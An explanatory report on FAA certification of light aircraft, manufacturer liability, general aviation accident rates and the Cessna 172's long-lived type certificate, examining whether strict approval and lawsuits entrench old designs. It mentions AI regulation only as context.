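# Certification, liability and safety innovation in light aircraft, with lessons for AI

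## How light aircraft are approved and how their makers are held liable

General aviation is all civil flying apart from the scheduled airlines. In the United States it includes corporate jets, crop-dusters, air ambulances and flight schools, but the typical aircraft is a small airplane with one piston engine, flown by its owner for pleasure or travel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil flying, oversees more than 275,000 general aviation aircraft, over 90 percent of the national register, according to its *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025).

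The FAA must approve a light airplane's design before anyone can sell it as a standard certified aircraft, and after a crash, injured people and the families of those killed can sue the maker. Both controls are meant to keep dangerous airplanes out of the air, but they also add to the cost of a new design, and pilots who cannot afford a new airplane keep flying old ones. It is therefore an open question whether strict control of new designs makes flying safer on balance or keeps older, less safe designs in use, an effect known as entrenchment. The question became relevant outside aviation in June 2026, with a call to regulate artificial intelligence the way the FAA regulates aircraft.

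### Approving a new design

A manufacturer starts by sending the FAA an application with a three-view drawing and some preliminary data. The application date determines the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. For small airplanes those rules are Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers airplanes of up to 19,000 pounds and 19 passengers. The manufacturer works to Part 23 as it stood on the application date and can ignore later amendments for three years. After that the application lapses, and a manufacturer that has not finished must apply again or ask for an extension, which usually means accepting newer rules.

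Some designs include features that the FAA's rules were not written for. *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three ways the FAA can handle them. The agency can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that one product. It can also grant an exemption from a rule, or find that the design does not meet the letter of a rule but reaches an equivalent level of safety in some other way. All three take documents and negotiation, and the FAA has conceded that they can be slow. An unusual design therefore costs more to approve than a conventional one, even when the unusual feature is meant to improve safety.

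The manufacturer and the FAA also have to agree on how to prove that the design meets each rule. The manufacturer proves this with a "means of compliance", a detailed standard that satisfies the rule's safety purpose if the design meets it. It can propose its own standard or use a consensus standard, written by an industry body such as ASTM International and accepted by the FAA. Consensus standards became much more important when new design rules for small airplanes took effect in 2017.

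Engineers then test the structure by loading it to 1.5 times the greatest load it should ever meet in service, and they check how systems behave when parts fail. Company pilots fly the prototype to its weight and speed limits and stall it, and FAA pilots repeat enough of these tests to confirm the results. The FAA authorizes specialists, many of them on the manufacturer's payroll, to make a large share of the technical findings on its behalf.

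If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. This certificate covers only the design, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, for which it must show that its quality system will produce airplanes that match it. Until the manufacturer has a production certificate, FAA inspectors check its airplanes one by one. Each finished airplane then gets its own airworthiness certificate.

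A type certificate has no expiry date, and its owner can sell it to another company. The holder can change the design by obtaining an amended type certificate, and anyone can seek a supplemental type certificate for a modification to airplanes already in service, such as a new cockpit display. A changed design must generally meet the latest rules, but the manufacturer may usually keep to the rules of the original certificate if the airplane weighs 6,000 pounds or less, as nearly every four-seater with a piston engine does. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive ordering owners to correct an unsafe condition. Otherwise, an approved design stays legal to build and fly even if the rules for new designs have become stricter.

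A company that wants to sell a new airplane must meet today's rules and pay for the whole certification process, while a company with an old certificate does not have to. The argument about entrenchment starts from this difference.

### Liability after a crash

Lawsuits over crashes are brought mostly under state law and do not go through the FAA. The plaintiffs are usually injured survivors or the families of people who died, and sometimes an insurer trying to recover what it paid for the airplane. They can sue the pilot or the pilot's estate, the owner, the shop that maintained the airplane, and the makers of the airframe, the engine and individual parts. Private pilots often carry modest insurance, which gives a plaintiff with a large claim a reason to sue a manufacturer.

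A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a careful company would have run, and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show only that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. California's supreme court adopted strict liability for products in 1963, in a case about a power tool, and most other states followed over the next two decades.

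A product can be defective because the factory made one example badly, because the maker gave inadequate warnings, or because the design was poor. Of these, design claims bear on certification, since a verdict against a design implicates every airplane built to the same drawings. To judge a design, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, while others ask whether a feasible alternative would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost.

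FAA approval does not settle whether a manufacturer is liable for a crash. Congress told the agency to set minimum standards, and the same body of law preserves people's other legal remedies. Courts have generally treated compliance with a minimum standard as evidence that a design was sound, which a jury may weigh against other evidence. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*, a widow blamed the design of the engine's fuel system for the 2005 crash of a Cessna 172 that killed her husband, the pilot. The trial judge held that the FAA's type certificate for the engine met the federal standard of care and dismissed most of the claim. In 2016 a federal appeals court reversed, holding that the certificate did not bar a design claim under state law. By contrast, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law blocks most such suits over medical devices that have gone through the Food and Drug Administration's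 full pre-market approval.

Before 1994, there was no time limit on manufacturers' liability, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), which put the average age of the fleet at about 27 years. A company could be sued over an airplane it had sold decades earlier, even if the original buyer had long since resold it. Lawyers call this continuing exposure the liability tail, and it grows with every airplane that stays in service.

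### The safety record

Accident counts depend on the amount of flying, so analysts prefer the number of accidents per 100,000 hours flown. By that measure, general aviation has become much safer. GAO used records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and found that the rate fell from 10.4 in 1982 to 7.1 in 1998. The 1998 rate was still about 24 times that of the scheduled airlines.

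The fatal accident rate per 100,000 flight hours fell less steadily. The FAA's figure peaked at 1.12 in fiscal year 2011 and was 0.84 in fiscal year 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017). In the NTSB's calendar-year figures, the 2016 rate was the lowest in half a century. There were 386 deaths that year, compared with 631 in 1997 (Insurance Journal, 2017).

Two series of accident figures cover the years since. The FAA publishes one by fiscal year. The other, by calendar year, is *Overall Accident Data* from the Air Safety Institute of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a pilots' group. The institute published its figures for 2024, the latest complete year, in November 2026, and AIN reported them in *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026).

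| Year | All accidents (AOPA Air Safety Institute; 2024 from AIN) | Fatal accidents (same source) | Fatal accidents, fiscal year (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.56 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 4.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2020 | 4.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2021 | 4.28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2022 | 4.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 3.86 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2024 | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.68 (estimate) |

*Accidents per 100,000 hours flown.*

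The FAA and AOPA series both fall over the period, but they moved in opposite directions in 2022. The FAA counted 242 fatal accidents that year and AOPA counted 181, though their figures imply nearly the same number of flight hours. Part of the gap is probably because they count different aircraft. AOPA leaves out gliders, balloons, gyrocopters and airplanes above 12,500 pounds, according to the AOPA Air Safety Institute's *The Richard G. McSpadden Report*.

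More recent figures are provisional. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a partnership between the FAA and the industry, reported a fatal rate of 0.61 for 2025, the lowest on record, but noted that more than 250 people a year still die (*FlySafe Flyer*, winter issue, 2026). Its estimate for fiscal 2026 was 0.52 in late August, with more than a month of the year left (*FlySafe Flyer*, summer issue, 2026).

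Pilots cause most of these accidents. GAO found pilot error in 80 percent of fatal accidents and 72 percent of nonfatal ones between 1994 and 1998, and mechanical failure in 13 and 25 percent, respectively. The share due to pilots was much the same in 2024. AIN gives 642 pilot-related accidents out of 902 in noncommercial airplanes, and 98 out of 139 fatal ones. The deadliest kind of accident is loss of control in flight, in which the airplane departs from the path or speed the pilot intended, often because it has slowed until the wing stalls. *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (Walsh, 2026) reports an analysis of NTSB records for 2016 to 2025 by Aviation Performance Solutions, a company that trains pilots to handle such upsets. The company attributed 15 percent of airplane accidents but 44 percent of deaths to loss of control in flight.

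An airplane's design can make a pilot's error more or less likely and more or less deadly. A clearer warning before a stall will save some inattentive pilots, and stronger seats will save others after they have made the mistake. The NTSB's coding allows for more than one cause, and the agency assigned several to 71 percent of the accidents from 2008 to 2010 that had a finding, according to GAO's *General Aviation Safety* (2012). A finding of pilot error also doesn't protect the manufacturer in court, since federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of damages suits. The pilot-error figures do show that better design has to work largely through the pilot, and that training and weather information are competing ways to save lives.

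### What accident rates can and cannot show

The number of hours flown is the weakest part of an accident rate. Nobody records the hours centrally, so the FAA estimates them from an annual survey of aircraft owners, who report from logbooks or from memory. Between 2004 and 2010, only 43 to 47 percent of the owners responded. A contractor found no sign of serious bias but could compare respondents with nonrespondents only by aircraft type and age. GAO concluded that the estimates may be too imprecise to reveal small changes in the accident rate.

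Changes in flying hours alone can also move the accident rate. In 2021 accidents rose from 1,051 to 1,124, yet the rate fell by 9 percent because estimated flying hours had recovered from the pandemic year. Chance also affects the figures. Fatal accidents fell from 186 in 2023 to 164 in 2024, but random variation would produce a gap that large about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. A single year's "record low" is therefore much weaker evidence than a trend over a decade or more.

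The mix of flying also affects the fatal accident rate. According to GAO, personal flights made up 40 percent of airplane hours and 77 percent of fatal accidents between 1999 and 2010, while corporate flights, which have professional crews, made up 14 percent of hours and 1 percent of fatal accidents. If five of every hundred hours moved from personal to corporate flying, the overall fatal accident rate would fall by about 9 percent, even if no airplane or pilot became safer. For comparison, the FAA's goal for the decade from 2009 to 2018 was a 10 percent cut.

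Accident rates can fall without any change in airplane design. GAO reported that when the FAA tightened its supervision of flight instructors around Orlando in 1998, accidents and incidents in training there fell by 60 percent in two years. The FAA credits weather cameras in Alaska with an 85 percent reduction in weather-related accidents between 2007 and 2014. A change in the accident rate for the whole fleet therefore cannot show whether the approval system works. Comparing particular designs flown for similar purposes gives better evidence, though careful pilots may prefer certain designs, which would skew the comparison.

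New designs also reach the fleet slowly. US manufacturers shipped 2,816 aircraft in 2000, a little over 1 percent of an active fleet of about 219,000. At that pace, even a large gain in the safety of new airplanes would take decades to show in the national accident rate.

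## The Cessna 172: a 1950s design still built under its original approval

The Cessna 172 is a four-seat airplane with one piston engine, a high wing and a fixed nosewheel. Flight schools worldwide use it for training. Cessna and its successor, Textron Aviation, have built more than 44,000, a record for any airplane. Textron still sells the 172 under type certificate 3A12, which the FAA's predecessor issued in the mid-1950s. If strict approval of new designs keeps old ones in production, the 172 should be an example.

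### What has changed since 1955

The 172's certificate dates from the 1950s, but a new 172 is only partly the 1950s airplane that pilots sometimes call it. *Type Acceptance Report TAR 96/15* (2018), from the Aircraft Certification Unit of New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, is a public record of each model's approval date and rules.

| Model | Approved | Main change | Rules the design had to meet |
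|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | November 1955 | First version, with a Continental engine | Part 3 of the Civil Air Regulations |
| 172D | June 1962 | Rear window | Part 3 |
| 172I | December 1967 | Four-cylinder Lycoming engine | Part 3 |
| 172M | May 1972 | Drooped leading edge on the wing | Part 3 |
| 172Q | October 1982 | Larger engine, higher maximum weight | Part 3 plus a few paragraphs of Part 23 |
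| 172R | June 1996 | Fuel injection, new seats | Part 23 of 1965 plus selected later paragraphs |
| 172S | May 1998 | More power | As for the 172R |

Part 23 replaced Part 3 in 1965, but the 172 stayed on the older rules for another two decades. Cessna redesigned the tail, changed engine suppliers and raised the maximum weight from 2,200 to 2,550 pounds, all through amended type certificates. In that time regulators added only three paragraphs of Part 23 to the certification basis, covering the fuel system, a placard and the airspeed indicator's markings.

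Cessna stopped building piston airplanes in 1986, and when it resumed ten years later, it revived the 172 instead of launching a new design. In a position paper of June 1995, the FAA asked Cessna to move the revived model, the 172R, from Part 3 to some version of the newer Part 23. During the negotiations, the FAA offered to let Cessna choose the version, down to the subparagraph, as long as the 172R could meet it without undue changes to the planned design. It also agreed not to impose later requirements unless it believed safety required them. Cessna applied in September 1995 and received approval nine months later. The 172S, the model now on sale, was approved in less than six months.

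The *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2025) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the requirements Cessna and the FAA settled on for the 172R. The aircraft has to meet the 1965 version of Part 23 with its first six amendments, except for about sixty sections where later versions apply.

The seat rule shows what Cessna gained by choosing. In 1988 the FAA began requiring makers of new small airplanes to put their seats through two crash tests with dummies. One simulates a mainly downward impact, and the other a mainly forward one that peaks at 26 g for the front seats. The seats and belts have to hold, and the loads on the dummy's head, chest and spine must stay under set limits. The 172R's certification basis includes the forward test and the requirements that seats and belts hold, but omits the downward test and the load limits. These are minimum requirements, and Cessna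 may have done better. The 172R was a clear advance on the 1986 model, which did not have to pass a dynamic crash test. But a company that applied to certify a new four-seater in 1995 had to meet the whole rule.

FAA operating rules require shoulder harnesses in the front seats of small airplanes built after July 1978, and in every seat of those built after December 1986, regardless of when the design was certified. A regulator can therefore require improvements in new copies of an old design without reopening its certificate.

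The cockpit has changed most. In 2005 Cessna began offering the Garmin G1000, which replaces most of the round dials with electronic screens, and it later added an integrated autopilot. For the G1000, the FAA applied 1990s versions of dozens of paragraphs of its certification rules and added a special condition on protection from strong radio fields. The most recent equipment must also meet a few paragraphs of the 2017 rules.

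The engine has changed much less. The 172S has an air-cooled, 180-horsepower engine from a family that Lycoming first certified in the mid-1950s, and it runs on leaded gasoline. Electronic ignition had become normal in cars by the 1980s, but EASA added it to the 172S's data sheet only in November 2025.

An old certification basis can also hinder small improvements. In 2007 Cessna wanted white anti-collision lights, but the version of the rule that applied to the 172 required red. A later version allowed white but required four times the light intensity, so Cessna could not simply adopt it for the 172. The FAA had to make a formal finding that the white light was equally safe. It had to make a similar finding for an LED position light because the rule's color calculations assumed incandescent bulbs.

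### The rule on changed products

The FAA and Cessna reached their agreement on the 172R before a general rule pushed changed designs toward current standards. The FAA adopted such a rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000).

Section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*) normally requires an applicant to show that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the standards in force on the date of the application. Older standards are acceptable if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical. The FAA automatically treats a change as significant if it alters the airplane's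 general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. For example, replacing a metal airframe with a composite one would be significant.

By default, changes to airplanes within the 6,000-pound limit, such as the 172, must instead meet the rules in their original certificates. The FAA can require compliance with a later rule only if it finds the change significant in some area, and not if the later rule would add little safety or be impractical.

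A manufacturer can keep amending an existing type certificate until a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch. Section 21.19 then requires a new certificate, according to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

Congress ordered a review of these rules in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner developed from a 1960s design. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory group, recommended in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) that the FAA count all earlier relevant design changes when it judges whether a new one is significant. It also recommended that the FAA compare the resulting design with a defined reference design when it decides whether a new certificate is necessary. Both recommendations would make it harder to change a design substantially through a series of small steps.

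### The argument that strict approval entrenches old designs

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, described two ways to regulate danger. Under standard setting, companies carry on until an agency shows that something is too hazardous. Under screening, a company must get permission before it starts. Huber observed that US regulators set standards for cars but screen aircraft. He made the same argument at length that year in a law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation".

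Under screening, the applicant has to pay for the evidence, loses income while it waits, and does not get approval if the evidence is inconclusive. Huber gave the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests. Its maker will not submit it if the expected profit is $19 million, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe. The cost of approval depends little on how many units the company sells, so screening favors products with large sales over those that sell in small numbers, such as light aircraft.

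Old products escape most of this because their makers and users would notice stricter rules and fight them, while people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared do not know what they missed. Customers keep using the old product, and Huber concluded that too much regulation of new risks can make life more dangerous.

Huber's argument depends on new products being safer than the ones they replace. He thought they almost always were, but he supported this with examples, such as plastic bottles replacing glass ones that could explode, and gave no figures for aircraft. Aviation also doesn't fit his scheme perfectly, since the 172 was itself screened, and old airplanes escape only the later tightening of the rules. Huber proposed that agencies compare a new product with the one it would replace. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration could not approve a new sweetener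 merely because it was safer than saccharin. For light aircraft, his test would be whether a new four-seater was safer than the old four-seaters its buyers would otherwise fly.

Economists have since worked on the same problem under the name vintage-differentiated regulation, meaning rules that are stricter for newer equipment. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, surveyed this work, and a law journal published a version of the survey in 2006. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, set out a simple model of why such rules keep old machines running. Suppose a machine costs *M*, earns *R* a year and costs *C(t)* to maintain at age *t*, with maintenance growing more expensive over time. Buyers will pay for a new machine only if its earnings, less maintenance, cover the price over its working life *T*, allowing for interest at rate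 *i*:

∫₀ᵀ [R − C(t)] e^(−it) dt ≥ M

In a competitive market the two sides are equal. Owners scrap a machine when a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns that year, so *C(T) = R*. If regulation raises *M*, fewer people buy new machines until scarcity pushes up *R*. Owners can then afford more maintenance, so *T* increases. For airplanes, *R* is what a year of flying is worth to the owner.

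Howard Gruenspecht estimated the effect in 1982 for the 1981 US car emission standards. According to Stavins's summary, the standards cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years because buyers kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. After six years, enough old cars had worn out that emissions of all three pollutants were below the level expected without the standards, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent below it.

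Stavins expected the effect to be worse for longer-lived equipment, and airplanes last far longer than cars. He also expected it to be worse where new equipment is much better than old. One study in his survey found that environmental rules had raised the average age of US power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, yet plant age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. He suggested that new plants in that period may not have been much cleaner than old ones. If so, keeping the old plants running added little pollution.

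Strict rules for new products can also be worth their side effects. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues confirmed in a formal model that tighter exhaust standards keep old cars on the road longer. They also found that pollution per mile from new US cars had fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s, and that the standards had caused at least half of the decline. They estimated that tightening the standards further would still have made society better off, but that higher registration fees for old, dirty cars would have achieved much more, because owners would have scrapped them.

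### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose every airplane in a fleet starts with a risk of 1.0. Each year owners replace a fixed share of the fleet, chosen at random, with the same number of airplanes of a new design.

| Case | Risk of new designs | Replaced each year | Share of new designs after 20 years | Average risk after 20 years |
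|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screening, slow replacement | 0.5 | 1% | 18% | 0.91 |
| Strict screening, fast replacement | 0.5 | 5% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Lighter screening, fast replacement | 0.9 | 5% | 64% | 0.94 |

New designs are equally safe in the first two cases, so the difference between them is the harm from slow replacement. But if strict approval slows replacement, a regulator cannot achieve the second case and must choose between the first and the third. Strict screening does better in this comparison, because designs that are only 10 percent safer do not help much even when they spread quickly.

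Strict screening lowers average risk by 0.091 over the 20 years (18.2 percent of the fleet times a gain of 0.5). Lighter screening replaces 64.2 percent of the fleet, so it matches that reduction if its new designs are about 14 percent safer than the old ones, and does better if they are safer still. But this assumes that approval alone accounts for slow replacement. If lighter screening raised replacement only from 1 to 2 percent a year, because buyers still found new airplanes too expensive, its designs would have to be about 27 percent safer to match strict screening.

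Which kind of screening is safer also depends on the time horizon. Suppose that lighter screening produces designs 20 percent safer and that owners replace 5 percent of the fleet a year. After 20 years the average risk is 0.87, compared with 0.91 under strict screening. But the average risk can never fall below 0.8 under lighter screening, while under strict screening it slowly approaches 0.5. From year 45 on, the strictly screened fleet is safer.

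### What approval costs and how old the fleet is

The actual rate of replacement is close to the slow case. Manufacturers delivered 1,772 piston aircraft in 2024 (NBAA, 2025). The US fleet had 138,960 active piston aircraft that year, according to the FAA's annual survey (Wood, 2026, in *GA*). The deliveries equal about 1.3 percent of the US fleet, and many of them went to buyers in other countries. Replacing 5 percent of the US fleet each year would take almost 7,000 aircraft.

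The fleet has aged accordingly. General aviation aircraft averaged about 27 years old in 2001, according to GAO. The average single-engine piston airplane is now 52.2 years old, according to *Not Dead Yet*, a blog post by the company Airworthy. Comparing the two figures overstates the change, because GAO also counted business jets, which are newer than single-engine piston airplanes. Still, Wood reports that nearly 30,000 active aircraft are 45 to 49 years old, so they date from the production boom of the late 1970s.

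Manufacturers seldom separate the cost of approval from the cost of developing an airplane, so estimates of the fixed cost of certification are loose. GAO noted in 2020 that FAA-sponsored studies from 2009 and 2013 had raised concerns about how difficult and slow it was to certify new designs and technologies, including ones that could improve safety. In a small market, the cost of approval is spread over fewer airplanes. If approval cost $50 million, for example, it would add $50,000 to the price of each airplane in a run of 1,000 and $250,000 in a run of 200. The second figure is more than the average price of a new piston aircraft in 1999, which was $220,000 according to GAO.

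Owners also fly old airplanes for reasons other than certification. Cessna's ten-year halt in production, which left a gap in the fleet, had more to do with lawsuits and falling demand. Buyers' tastes matter too. In the late 1960s Cessna certified an intended successor to the 172, the 177 Cardinal, with a sleeker shape and wider doors. Cessna had already paid for that approval, but customers still preferred the 172. The Cardinal went out of production in 1978.

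### The 172's own safety record

An old design does harm only if it is more dangerous than the airplanes that would replace it, and the 172 is one of the safest light airplanes flying. Around 2011, the magazine *Aviation Consumer* compared accident records by model and put the 172 at roughly 0.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, when the rate for general aviation as a whole was a little over 1.1. The Diamond DA40, a composite four-seater certified around 2000, did somewhat better than the 172. Cirrus models of about the same age did considerably worse in their first decade, although they had more safety equipment.

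Part of the 172's advantage comes from its design. With its flaps down it stalls at about 48 knots, so it usually hits the ground slowly. Part 23 long allowed single-engine airplanes to stall at up to 61 knots. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so an airplane that hits at 61 knots must absorb about 60 percent more energy per pound than one that hits at 48. Buyers of new airplanes often want speed, which usually means a smaller wing and a higher stall speed.

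The rest may come from how people use it. Many 172s belong to flight schools, where instructors supervise the flying and most flights stay near an airport in good weather. Fast new airplanes make longer trips and meet more weather. A raw comparison therefore favors the 172, by an amount that we cannot work out from the accident rates. The DA40 is a fairer comparison because flight schools use it too, and its lead over the 172 was much smaller than the 50 percent gain assumed for new designs in the worked example.

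How much an owner gains by replacing an old airplane depends heavily on the new one. Trading a 1965 Cessna 172 for a faster new design brings better crash protection but also a higher landing speed and, probably, more demanding flights. A new 172S has shoulder harnesses in every seat, stronger seats and a modern cockpit, and it flies much like the old 172. Textron can offer the 172S because the rules let the company keep amending the 1955 certificate.

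## Lawsuits and the collapse of light-aircraft production, 1978 to 1994

US manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994 (Stolzer, *The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, 1998). Piston airplanes accounted for most of the drop. Their sales fell from about 14,000 to 555 (Rodriguez, *Tort Reform & GARA*, 2005).

Cessna, Piper and Beech dominated the business. Cessna, the largest, stopped building piston airplanes in 1986. Piper's sales in 1990 were less than 2 percent of their level in the 1970s, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection the next year. Beech stayed in the market but built far fewer piston airplanes. GAO found that the industry's workforce shrank by 65 percent between 1978 and 1988.

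The manufacturers blamed lawsuits, and in 1994 Congress passed a law barring most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old. If they were right, liability made new airplanes scarce and kept owners flying old ones, as Huber expected strict approval to do. Skeptics replied that the industry had built too many airplanes in the 1970s and then run into a recession.

### The liability tail and the insurers

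About 200,000 fixed-wing general aviation aircraft were flying in 1984, some of them built in the 1940s, and any of them could lead to a lawsuit. At least one suit concerned a 47-year-old airplane. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 900 suits open at the peak in the early 1980s. Cessna built no piston airplanes for eight years after 1986, but it still spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits over old ones, about as much as it had once spent on research and development.

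In most states a plaintiff could also collect the whole award from a defendant who was only slightly at fault. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) describes a suit over a two-seat trainer that crashed into a building while illegally carrying a third occupant, a small boy with no seat or belt. The pilot failed to pay a $750,000 judgment, and a court ordered Cessna to pay the boy $1 million.

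Insurers began to withdraw. An underwriter at Lloyd's of London said that the market would insure aviation but "not the risks of the American legal system". The manufacturers had to carry most of the risk themselves. By 1987 Piper had no outside liability insurance, while Cessna covered the first $50 million of its own losses each year and Beech the first $100 million. Ed Bolen, who worked on the 1994 law as a Senate aide, recalled in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that nobody wanted to buy Piper out of bankruptcy because nobody could estimate the cost of future claims over aircraft it had already sold.

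### What liability cost per airplane

In 1986 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) commissioned a study that put the industry's costs for claims and legal defense at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. These figures, which GAO cites, cover makers of engines and parts as well as airframes. Later writers give nearly the same amounts for other years. Rodriguez gives $24 million for 1978 and more than $200 million for 1992, and Stolzer quotes an insurance claims manager who gives $24 million for 1979 and $200 million for 1993 and calls them premiums. The amounts all seem to come from the industry, and the dates are uncertain. If GAMA's dates are right, costs grew about four and a half times after inflation, since consumer prices nearly doubled between 1976 and 1986.

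In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper calculated that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for each aircraft they built that year. Campaigners for a new law often cited this figure. It depends heavily on how many aircraft the companies built, as a similar calculation for the whole industry shows.

| Year | Liability cost | Aircraft shipped | Cost per aircraft shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $24 million | 15,451 | $1,550 |
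| 1986 | $210 million | 1,495 | $140,500 |
| 1979 | $24 million | about 14,000 | $1,700 |
| 1993 | $200 million | about 950 | $210,500 |

*The first two rows combine GAO's cost figures with GAMA's shipment totals. The last two use the claims manager's figures from Stolzer.*

Between 1976 and 1986 the cost per aircraft rose about ninetyfold, because total cost rose almost ninefold while shipments fell to about a tenth. If manufacturers had still shipped 15,451 aircraft in 1986, the same $210 million would have come to about $13,600 each. Similarly, the 1993 total spread over 1979 shipments comes to about $14,300 each.

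Tarry and Truitt object to dividing a manufacturer's liability premium by the number of new airplanes it builds. They imagine a company with 100,000 airplanes in service that builds 200 more in a year and pays $20 million for liability insurance. That works out to $100,000 per new airplane, but nearly all of the risk comes from the old ones. The company would owe almost the same amount if it built nothing, as Cessna found after 1986.

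A company deciding whether to build another airplane should therefore count only the liability that airplane will add. As a rough estimate, the industry's annual liability cost of $210 million, spread over the 200,000 aircraft then flying, comes to about $1,050 a year each, or $31,500 over a 30-year life, ignoring interest and any further rise in costs. The average new single-engine piston airplane sold for nearly $112,000 in 1990, according to GAO. By this estimate, liability added much less to the cost of a new airplane than the manufacturers said, though it was still more than a quarter of the price.

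Manufacturers tried to recover the cost of lawsuits over their old airplanes from the few new ones they sold. A competitor with no old fleet in the United States could charge less. Stolzer quotes the head of a business aviation association, who told Congress in 1993 that France had become the leading supplier of training aircraft to the US market.

### Cleveland v. Piper: why FAA approval did not bar a lawsuit

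The Piper Super Cub is a two-seat light airplane with one seat behind the other and a small wheel under the tail. On the ground its nose points upward and blocks much of the pilot's view ahead. In July 1983 Edward Cleveland planned to tow a glider with a Super Cub so that a cameraman could film it for a television commercial. With help from an FAA-certified mechanic, he took out the front seat, mounted a camera in its place and flew from the back seat.

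The owner of the airport in Los Lunas, New Mexico, doubted that the plan was safe or legal. He closed the airport and parked his van on the runway. Cleveland tried to take off anyway and hit the van. His head struck the camera, and he suffered severe brain injuries.

His wife sued Piper on his behalf. In 1986 a jury found Piper negligent because the design gave a pilot in the rear seat too little forward view and that seat had no shoulder harness. The jury put the damages at $2.5 million, which the trial judge cut to $1,042,500 to reflect Piper's share of the blame. An appeals court then ordered a new trial because the verdict form had kept jurors from weighing Piper's fault against that of the people responsible for the collision with the van.

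Before the new trial, Piper also argued that because the FAA had approved the Super Cub, federal law displaced, or preempted, any state claim that its design was defective. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *Cleveland v. Piper Aircraft Corporation* (1993), writing that FAA approval was "not intended to be the last word on safety". The judges pointed out that the Federal Aviation Act provided for minimum standards and preserved other legal remedies. They also noted that Congress had later barred states from regulating airline fares and routes but had passed no such ban for safety, and that the FAA checked manufacturers' work only by sampling it.

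Piper also argued that it could not obey both the FAA and a state jury. The judges disagreed, because the FAA's rule on visibility required a view good enough for safe operation without specifying how to provide it. Cleveland had evidence that Piper could have met a higher standard by raising the rear seat, and no rule prevented the company from installing a harness.

In 1969 the FAA adopted a rule that gave manufacturers three ways to protect occupants, one of which was a shoulder harness. The rule applied only to designs certified from September of that year. Piper built Cleveland's airplane in 1970 under a much older certificate, so the FAA never required it to comply. The harness claim could address a weakness in an old design that the certification rules did not require Piper to fix.

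The appeals court let the claim go ahead and ordered the new jury to reconsider the damages as well as the blame. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in *Piper Aircraft Corp. v. Cleveland* (1993).

Campaigners for reform made the case notorious, often in a distorted form. Stolzer lists what is evidently the same crash among lawsuits that many people considered frivolous, but writes that the pilot was filming while seated backward and won $2.5 million. The account leaves out the van, the reduced award and the order for a new trial. Other stories on such lists may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence of how the courts usually treated manufacturers.

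Other manufacturers kept trying Piper's defense. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation*, the widow of a man killed in the 2005 crash of a Cessna 172 alleged that engine vibration had loosened the screws holding the carburetor together, so that raw fuel leaked into the engine. Lycoming had made the engine in 1969 to a certified design. The Third Circuit noted in 2016 that the rules for flying include a general ban on careless or reckless operation, which a jury can apply to almost any conduct, but the rules for design have no equivalent. The judges refused to treat the type certificate as a substitute for one. They added that the 1994 law would have been pointless if federal approval already barred such suits.

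The decision left Lycoming with the narrower defense that state law required a change the FAA would not have allowed. The trial judge accepted this defense, but the appeals court reversed again in 2018. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corp* (2018), Lycoming had produced no clear evidence that the FAA would have refused a change. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2020. *The Case for Federal Preemption* (Corwin, 2025) explains that appeals courts still disagree about how far federal aviation rules displace state law.

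### Whether lawsuits caused the collapse

The manufacturers' best evidence came from Beech, which reviewed 203 crashes of its airplanes over four years. Federal investigators had examined all of them and blamed none on a defect in design or manufacture. Plaintiffs still sued over many of the crashes, seeking an average of $10 million. Beech won most of the cases but spent an average of $530,000 on each accident, more than $100 million in all.

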